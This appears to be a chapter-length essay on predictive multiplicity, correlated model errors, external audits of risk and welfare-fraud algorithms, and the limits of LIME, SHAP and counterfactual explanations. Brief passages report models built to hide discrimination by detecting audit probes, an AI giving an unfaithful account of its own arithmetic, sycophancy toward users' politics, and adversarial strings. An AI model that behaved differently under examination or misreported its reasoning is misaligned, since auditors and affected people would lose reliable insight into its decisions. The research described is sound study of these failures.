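The three leading models were right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered test questions and résumé ratings, found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% in that study, below the best single model's 90.5%.

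Agreement still makes a verdict more likely to be right. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 68% for a typical judge alone. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong. The panel in *SynthAVE* also outperformed each of its members. But a more independent panel is not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, which raised the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models alone.

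Suppose the loan applicant tries two other banks that have built their own models, and both refuse her. Three refusals from separately built models are better evidence than three from copies of one supplier's model, but all three models may underestimate her because they rely on years in the current job. Shared errors would also leave her without a lender, whereas she might get a loan from one of the banks if their models disagreed. Lockfisch and colleagues accept that multiplicity can be beneficial when it prevents such systematic exclusion, but they consider it a serious risk in medicine, where patients arguably have a right to consistent treatment.

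### Averaging, abstaining and choosing at random

A bank could train many models and average their scores. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, explain why this reduces disagreement. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the average squared errors of two models, $E_{\text{avg}}$ the error of their averaged score, and $D$ the average squared difference between their scores. Then

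$$D = 2\,(E_1+E_2-2E_{\text{avg}})$$

If two models disagree a lot, averaging them must reduce the error a lot. So when combining more models no longer reduces the error, separately trained combinations cannot disagree much. For one common method of combining $k$ models, Eaton and colleagues prove that the expected disagreement, $D$, is at most four times the reduction in error from using $2k$ models instead. If doubling the number of models lowers the squared error from 0.200 to 0.199, $D$ is at most 0.004, which corresponds to a typical difference in scores of about 0.06. A difference of that size could still move an applicant's score from 0.71 to above 0.75.

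Averaging makes the result more stable but not necessarily right. The proof also holds for inaccurate models, and if all the models have learned the same misleading proxy, their average will reflect it too. Asking a language model in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the effect of order but takes twice the compute. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, this changed the accuracy of typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

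A hospital could instead accept a diagnosis only when several networks agree and send the other cases to a doctor. Lockfisch and colleagues tried this with groups of two, five and ten networks. In most tests the groups disagreed with each other less than single networks did, and a larger share of the diagnoses they gave were correct. But the hospital would need more doctors, and they would never see the cases in which all the networks make the same mistake, as happened with some of the chest X-rays.

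Picking a model at random for each person would give a borderline applicant some chance of a loan instead of a certain refusal. But the bank would be less consistent, since the same application could succeed one day and fail the next. Singh and Castillo note that the people involved often dislike randomisation. They also object to averaging because it makes a score harder to interpret, whereas under their lowest-risk policy each score comes from one readable model. They limit their argument to punitive decisions, where the individual is harmed if the risk is overestimated. If a bank lent to anyone whom at least one model approved, it would instead be the bank that lost money from errors, and borrowers who could not repay would suffer too.

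### Human judges also disagree

Defenders of learned models can reply that people are no more consistent. Yagubyan cites research from 2021 in which people comparing computer-generated texts were inconsistent about 20% of the time. Two of the Catalan models disagreed about only 9% of inmates, and two prison officials probably wouldn't agree much more often. Grove and Meehl suspected that inconsistency was one reason why clinicians did worse than formulas. So predictive multiplicity is not a good reason to return decisions to individual discretion.

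However, people may be less likely than models to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Kohli's human annotators were also more independent than the models, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the task. That comparison is biased in people's favour, because the correct answer was whatever most annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

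Disagreement between people is also easier to discover than disagreement between models. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask another doctor, who may see something different in the same scan. If the hospital runs the scan through its network again, it will get the same answer. Someone would have to train another, equally good network to find out that it disagrees.

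## What can be learned by testing a system from outside

Someone who can run thousands of scans through a hospital's network, or look up thousands of past decisions, can learn a lot about the system without seeing inside it. An *audit* is a structured check of this kind, made against stated criteria by someone who did not build the system.

### Comparing two groups

Suppose an auditor suspects that the bank's model treats applicants with foreign names unfairly. She first has to choose a criterion for fairness, because a model can meet one and fail the others. She could check whether the model approves these applicants as often as others, whether it makes mistakes about both groups equally often, or whether changing only the name ever changes a decision.

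For the first criterion, she can draw a random sample of decisions about each group and compare the approval rates. Two samples will differ a little by chance even if the model treats both groups alike, so she needs enough cases to tell a real difference from an accident. If $\bar p$ is the average of the two approval rates and $d$ is the difference she wants to detect, the number of cases she needs in each group is about

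$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\;\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{d^2}$$

The value 1.96 means the auditor will raise a false alarm in 5% of audits where there is no difference, and 0.84 means she will detect a real difference of size $d$ in 80% of audits. To detect a difference between approval rates of 60% and 50%, she needs about 390 cases per group. For rates of 52% and 50%, she needs about 9,800 per group, because a difference one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many cases.

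Even a clear difference between the two groups would not show that the names caused it, since the groups may also differ in income or debts. If the auditor can submit applications herself, she can take 100 realistic ones and submit each twice, changing only the name. Suppose the decision changes in ten of the 100 pairs, and the application with the foreign name does worse each time. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 such audits. If the model always gives the same score to the same application, even one changed decision proves the name mattered in that case.

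This design needs far fewer cases, because it compares each application with a copy of itself under a different name. But it only tests the effect of the name, so it will not show whether the model lowers scores for people with foreign qualifications.

### Looking for rare failures

The auditor might instead look for a particular kind of failure, such as a very low score for someone who is obviously able to repay. Suppose she tests $n$ random applications and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 30,000 clean tests, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A bank that scores 500,000 applications a year could still make up to 50 such mistakes.

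The auditor cannot rule out the remaining failures by trying every possible case. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow 1,048,576 combinations, and each further input doubles the number. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. She might assume that similar applications get similar scores, but that assumption can fail at a point she did not test. Her 95% figure also covers only applications like the ones she sampled. If the bank starts lending to students, she will have to test again.

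### The COMPAS dispute

Outsiders often cannot submit cases and have to work from records of past decisions, as the news organisation ProPublica had to when it examined COMPAS in 2016. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records to see who was arrested again within two years.

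COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer labels scores up to 4 as low risk. ProPublica counted anyone with a higher score as flagged. Its main comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, and the table shows the results for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 45% | 23% |
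| Reoffenders not flagged | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were flagged almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), analysed the same data and rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that the score was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races, as the last row of the table roughly confirms. According to CJI, a criminal justice institute, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also analysed the data and found no predictive bias by race.

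Both sets of figures can be correct, because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates. The dispute was about which criterion a fair score should meet, so more data could not have settled it.

An auditor also has to decide which groups to compare. ProPublica estimated that, among people with high scores, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. So the score was unfair to women in Broward County by Northpointe's own standard. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use.

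ProPublica's data had flaws too. When its reporters checked 400 of their matches between scores and criminal records, 3.75% were wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious error in the two-year data. ProPublica had dropped non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two years, but kept some reoffenders whom it should have dropped by the same rule. This made reoffending look more common than it was and inflated the share of flagged people who reoffended. The error had little effect on the false positive rates, because those are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

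### Guessing at a secret formula

ProPublica also used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to compare the scores of Black and white defendants with similar ages, criminal records and later behaviour. It estimated that the Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a score above the low band.

This estimate is less secure than the error rates. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker used public data to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula. They found that an extra year of age did not always change the score by the same amount, although the developer's guide indicated that it did. After they allowed for this, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. ProPublica's regression had sorted defendants into three age bands, so it treated a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age. If Black defendants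 were younger on average within a band, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues were also guessing, though the developer's reply suggested that they were right about age. They mainly argue that nobody outside the company should have had to guess. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe disclosed the basics of the formula, such as its use of education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. Secrecy also makes ordinary mistakes harder to catch. Rudin and colleagues found signs that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, and a defendant cannot check the calculation the way a prisoner could have checked Burgess's count of 21 factors.

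In 2018 Dressel and Farid reported that a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret formula that they said used 137 inputs. The developer of COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. It also complained that the study had no independent sample for checking its results.

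If COMPAS uses only a few inputs, it is less surprising that two inputs can match it, but the accuracy comparison still holds. Outsiders can make such a comparison without knowing the formula, as long as they have the scores and the outcomes. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right for about 65% of the people in the main sample, including those it did not flag. A rule that flagged nobody would have been right for about 55%.

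### Rotterdam's welfare model

Journalists got much better access to a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to look for welfare fraud. It scored about 30,000 people on 315 inputs, and each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. The city paused the model after outside auditors found, among other problems, that people could not tell whether it had flagged them, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

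Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the materials for its 2023 investigation. The city handed over the code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but had accidentally included it, without names, in the code of a web page that displayed charts.

To test the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Being recorded as a woman raised the average score by almost 0.02. Women's actual scores were only about 0.01 higher than men's, so other differences between the men and women in the data had partly hidden the effect of gender.

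The opposite was true for parents. Their share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When the reporters changed only whether people had children, parents with one child were over-represented by a factor of 1.09. Most of the original gap therefore came from characteristics that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. An auditor who only compared groups would have overestimated the effect of parenthood and underestimated the effect of gender.

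The reporters could not test every combination of 315 inputs, so they used interviews with welfare recipients to choose realistic profiles. When they gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged people more than five times as often as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man. Some of the resulting profiles may have been implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child, and scores for such profiles are weak evidence of how the model treats real people.

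Anyone with unlimited queries and a realistic set of cases could have run the same experiments. But queries could not have shown how poor the training data was. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores, but the data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients the city investigated at random. The city had found many of its cases through anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, so the model may have learned whom the city used to suspect. The "fraud" label also included honest mistakes.

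The documents also showed that the city's code included a test for unequal treatment, which the city confirmed nobody had used. They showed too that, in the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. If random checks find a violation in 21 of 100 cases, the model would find one in about 32 of 100.

Unlike ProPublica, Lighthouse did not have the label for each person, because the city did not release it. The reporters therefore could not calculate how often the model wrongly flagged women or parents. They could show that a characteristic raised people's scores, but not whether people with that characteristic broke the rules more often.

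### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam was developing a similar model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications to investigate. It used only 15 inputs, left out gender, nationality and age, and was designed so that people could see how each input affected the score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

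The city then tried the model on recent applications and had staff recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for several criteria.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
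| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who should not have been flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. It also measured its caseworkers the same way, which institutions seldom do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. Replacing them with the first version of the model would have changed who suffered from the errors.

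To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For people with non-Western nationalities, it gave less weight to applications that had deserved investigation and more weight to those that had not. It did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. In a new test, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

The city then used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the pilot.

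Lighthouse could explain only part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. That would explain the extra investigations, but not the change in which groups the model treated worse. Chance may have contributed, since a three-month pilot provides a limited number of errors to compare.

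The city could not foresee this result even though it could read the model, because error rates depend on who applies as well as on the rule. It learned the error rates only by checking new cases. An audit before launch therefore cannot replace audits during use.

The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, objected that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Improving the error rates could not fully resolve this objection. The city had removed some inputs, including age, in response to the council's criticism, but it went ahead with the pilot against the council's advice.

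### Four levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access that an auditor can have. The table applies them to the bank.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | Whether changing a name changes a score |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability behind a yes-or-no answer | How close a refusal was to the threshold |
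| White-box | All parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Whether anything inside the model responds to foreign names |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | How many borrowers with foreign names were in the records |

ProPublica had less than black-box access, because it could not choose the inputs. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse had white-box access and much of the outside-the-box material, but not the labels.

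Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the score most, using the same mathematics as gradient descent but changing the input instead of the parameters. This finds failures much faster than guessing and can find ones a person would not think to look for, such as an unintelligible string of characters that makes a language model misbehave.

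They also think that white-box access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If she cannot train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than a set of good answers, but its strength depends on how well the classifier works.

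*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. It notes that repeated queries are easy to run and show how the actual system behaves, regardless of its internal workings. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum may not be sufficient. In Rotterdam, input-output tests were enough to measure unequal treatment, but the reporters needed the data and documents to explain where it might have come from.

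Developers worry that auditors with more access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in a secure room at the company, or giving them an interface that runs their tests without letting them copy the parameters. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and mock data, and have the developer run them on the real ones.

For the investigation published in 2025, Lighthouse designed tests, and Amsterdam ran them and returned the totals, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. Lighthouse thinks this could become a template for auditing public algorithms. But the process was slow, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, and Lighthouse had to trust that the totals were genuine.

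### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

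*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the required calculation with an example. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's *impact ratio* is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the New York law does not set a minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has still complied.

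The ratio also does not account for sample size. With 100 people in each group, a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about 15% of the time. The auditor would need about 390 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The audit does not follow people after they are hired, so its selection rates cannot show whether the tool picks good employees.

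Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports, up to November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of the other companies may be breaking the law, but others may not be subject to it. This uncertainty, which gives *Null Compliance* its title, arises because employers have so much freedom to decide whether their software counts as an automated tool under the law.

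In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Many of the higher ratios are also uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 20 more people in the example had not stated their sex. If all were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio to 0.67. If all were women the tool selected, the ratio would rise to 1. When Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They admit that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%.

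The law lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. It also allows artificial test data when there are too few real cases, and 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors who used it generated the scores at random, and random scores give no information about how the tool treats people.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. According to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble identifying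 violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit.

Complaints are unlikely to fill this gap, because a rejected applicant who does not know software screened her has no reason to complain about it. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the department took complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. They say the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and they advise employers to prepare for closer checks.

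## Explanations produced after the decision, and models simple enough to read

An audit can show how often a bank's model wrongly refuses people, but an applicant who is refused usually wants to know why. If nobody can read the model, the bank can use a second method to produce an account of the decision afterwards, called a *post-hoc explanation*. Such an explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reports what produced the output. It can be clear and plausible without being faithful, like Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59. The bank could instead use an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, and would then need no separate explanation.

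### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates a complex model near a single case, and needs only the ability to run the model. To explain a decision about an applicant, the software:

1. makes many altered copies of her application
2. runs the model on each copy
3. gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original
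4. fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs, usually with only a few inputs
5. reports the inputs with the largest parameters in that formula as the most important.

If $f$ is the model, $g$ the linear formula and $\pi_i$ the weight of copy $x_i$, the fourth step chooses $g$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2$$

LIME is good at exposing crude shortcuts. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model that classified newsgroup messages as Christian or atheist with 92.4% accuracy. LIME's output showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers. A person can see without statistics that this is wrong, because those words would not help the model classify messages from anywhere else.

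The result depends on how far the copies may differ from the original. In the network with 21 parameters, the man who earns 40,000, owes 30,000 and has spent five years in his job scores 0.29, and his score stays the same for any income between 30,000 and 50,000. If all the copies have incomes in that range, LIME gives income a parameter of zero. He would conclude that income doesn't matter, although a pay rise of 20,000 would improve his score. If there are instead five equally weighted copies, with incomes from 20,000 to 60,000 in steps of 10,000, their scores are 0.20, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.38. The best straight line through them rises by about 0.04 for every extra 10,000, so he would expect any pay rise to help, but a rise of 10,000 wouldn't change his score.

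LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs can explain the same decision differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this uncertainty. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as those of its main rival, SHAP. A dishonest developer can exploit the copies, because many of them don't look like real applications. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can discriminate against real people but switch to harmless rules when it detects an artificial case, so LIME's explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

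### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It treats the model's inputs as the members and divides among them the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output for a comparison population.

Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.8 risk of default. Input A is her debts and input B is her time in the job. The software first fixes some inputs at her values, lets the others vary as they do in the population, and calculates the model's average output. The table gives these averages for two populations.

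| | All applicants | Applicants with large debts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input fixed | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Only A (debts) fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only B (time in the job) fixed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both fixed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.2 | 0.25 |

With all applicants as the baseline, fixing A first raises the average by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. Fixing A after B raises it by 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8. The Shapley value of A is the average of these two changes, 0.4. For B the changes are 0.1 and 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.6, the difference between her risk and the population's average.

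With $n$ inputs, the software averages over every order in which it could fix them. If $v(S)$ is the average output with the inputs in set $S$ fixed, the value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so in practice the software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

The applicant and the model are the same in the second column, but the main reason for her high risk has changed from her debts to her time in the job. Neither answer is a mistake, because her debts explain most of the difference between her and a typical applicant but very little of the difference between her and other people with large debts. A bank that gives her Shapley values without naming the population it compared her with has given her an incomplete explanation, and it could choose the population that makes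 its reasons look best.

Shapley values also depend on how the software fills in the inputs that are not fixed. Suppose a model uses only debts, and gives a risk of 0.8 to people with large debts and 0.2 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have large debts, so the average risk is 0.5. In one applicant's postcode, 80% of people have large debts. If the software fills in her debts using people with the same postcode, the average rises to 0.68, and the postcode gets a Shapley value of 0.09 although the model never uses it. If only 20% of people in the postcode had large debts, the value would be −0.09. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that the sign can reverse in this way for the same model and the same unused input. The usual version of SHAP avoids this problem by ignoring how inputs are related, but it runs the model on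 combinations that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the job.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that Shapley values change with how developers encode inputs such as age. A high Shapley value for age or race may raise legal concerns, so a developer might be tempted to pick an encoding that lowers it.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) make a more basic objection in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. One of their examples has two yes-or-no inputs. If input 1 is "yes", the output is always 1. If input 1 is "no", the output is 1.5 when input 2 is "yes" and −0.5 when input 2 is "no". When both inputs are "yes", only a change to input 1 could alter the output. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, input 1 gets a Shapley value of 0 in that case and input 2 gets 0.25. Input 1's contribution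 is +0.25 when the software fixes it before input 2 and −0.25 when the software fixes it after, so the two cancel out.

They propose a repair that replaces the average output with a $v(S)$ of 1 if fixing the inputs in $S$ guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise. In the example, input 1 gets a value of 1 and input 2 gets 0. They compared the two kinds of score on 11 datasets and concluded that there was essentially no correlation between the rankings, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap among the top inputs was 0.84 for a small set of flower measurements and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. The corrected score identifies which inputs determine the output but doesn't measure how far the output would otherwise move, so it serves a different purpose from the original.

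Shapley values are most trustworthy when the model adds up separate effects of its inputs. They then give each effect exactly, relative to the chosen comparison population, but people can usually read those effects from the model without them.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in 2017, partly with European data protection law in mind. In its strict form, the software looks for the smallest such change:

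$$\min_{v}\ \|v\|\quad\text{such that the decision for } x+v \text{ differs from the decision for } x$$

The loan applicant who scored 0.71 needs 0.75. Under the first bank's formula, she would get the loan if she earned about 4,200 more, owed about 2,600 less, or had spent about 1.4 years longer in her job. Somebody has to decide how to compare money with years before the software can calculate which change is smallest. The bank could also leave out changes that people cannot make.

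Anyone with access to the model can check this explanation by entering the changed application and seeing whether the decision changes. It also doesn't require her to understand the formula. But she can't safely use it as advice. If she moved to a job that paid 4,200 more, her years in the job would fall to zero and her score would be only 0.72. The bank might also retrain the model before she applies again.

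Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that practical software usually looks for any nearby case with a different decision, not the nearest one. A refused applicant who is shown such a case learns only about that case, whereas from the nearest one she would also know that every smaller change would still leave her refused.

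### Tests of faithfulness

With image models, people often use *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. They may take a map that highlights the lungs in a chest X-ray as evidence that the network used that part of the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

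Replacing the trained parameters with random ones changed the maps from GradCAM and those based on the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. But it barely changed the maps from two other methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training. Someone judging them by eye could easily have thought they were good explanations.

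A method that fails the test may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. In its experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because the map can depend on a network's parameters and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

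Different explanation methods also disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on several models. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both used large regions instead of single pixels.

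LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME estimates how the output changes near a case, while SHAP compares the case with a population. But people seldom treat the two methods as measuring different things. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

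### What the explanations cannot tell us

Mathematical results suggest that better software will not remove all of these problems. When a model has only one input, that input's Shapley value is the model's output minus the average output for the population. If the output is 0.7 and the average is 0.5, the value is 0.2, whether raising the input would increase or reduce the output. An applicant therefore can't use the value to work out whether to raise or lower the input.

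Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this point for methods, including SHAP, that are *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference from the average. Linear means roughly that an input whose effect is separate from the others gets the score it would get alone. As long as the possible models are fairly flexible, any score can be paired with any behaviour near the applicant. To build a model with a chosen pair, they leave its outputs unchanged near the applicant and alter those for people unlike her until it gives the chosen score. No rule for reading such scores can therefore be guaranteed to beat guessing at whether a higher income would help her.

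A guarantee has to cover even strange models that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because both questions were about small changes near a case. On images, every method was close to guessing.

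One recommendation is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times to answer it. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether small changes to any of ten inputs noticeably affect the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows very quickly if inputs have to change together. Still, an auditor who can run the model can directly answer some questions that people now try to answer with SHAP.

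Günther and colleagues ask whether we learn anything more about a model from an explanation than from the decision alone. They start with all the models that give an applicant the same score and keep only those that also fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if this smaller set is less able to fit arbitrary data than the original set. For a linear model, the gradient at one point is highly informative, because together with the score it determines the whole formula. If the model could be any smooth function, the gradient is uninformative, because the function could bend in any direction a short distance away. By the same standard, Shapley values are uninformative about decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) in general, but informative about shallow ones.

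This means that the applicant can't infer from a correct counterfactual how the bank treats other people, though it can still be useful to her, since she may care only about her own case. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could repair explanations by also disclosing how smooth or simple the model is, or by certifying that an explanation holds for everyone within a stated distance of the applicant.

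Inputs that carry similar information also make a model harder to explain. Suppose a bank records both years in the job and years with the employer, which are the same for most people. Two equally accurate networks might each rely on a different one. A ranking of the inputs by importance must then either change when the bank switches networks or be wrong about at least one of them. The bank can avoid this only by not saying which of the two inputs matters more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this as a theorem and gives a machine-checked proof. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that correlated inputs cause problems even for very simple functions, and proposes giving one score to a group of inputs, which for the bank would mean a single score for "length of employment".

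### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give reasons in ordinary words. Many recent models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of steps, before answering. The model generates these steps in the same way as any other text. They look like a record of how it reached its answer, and researchers have to test whether that record is faithful.

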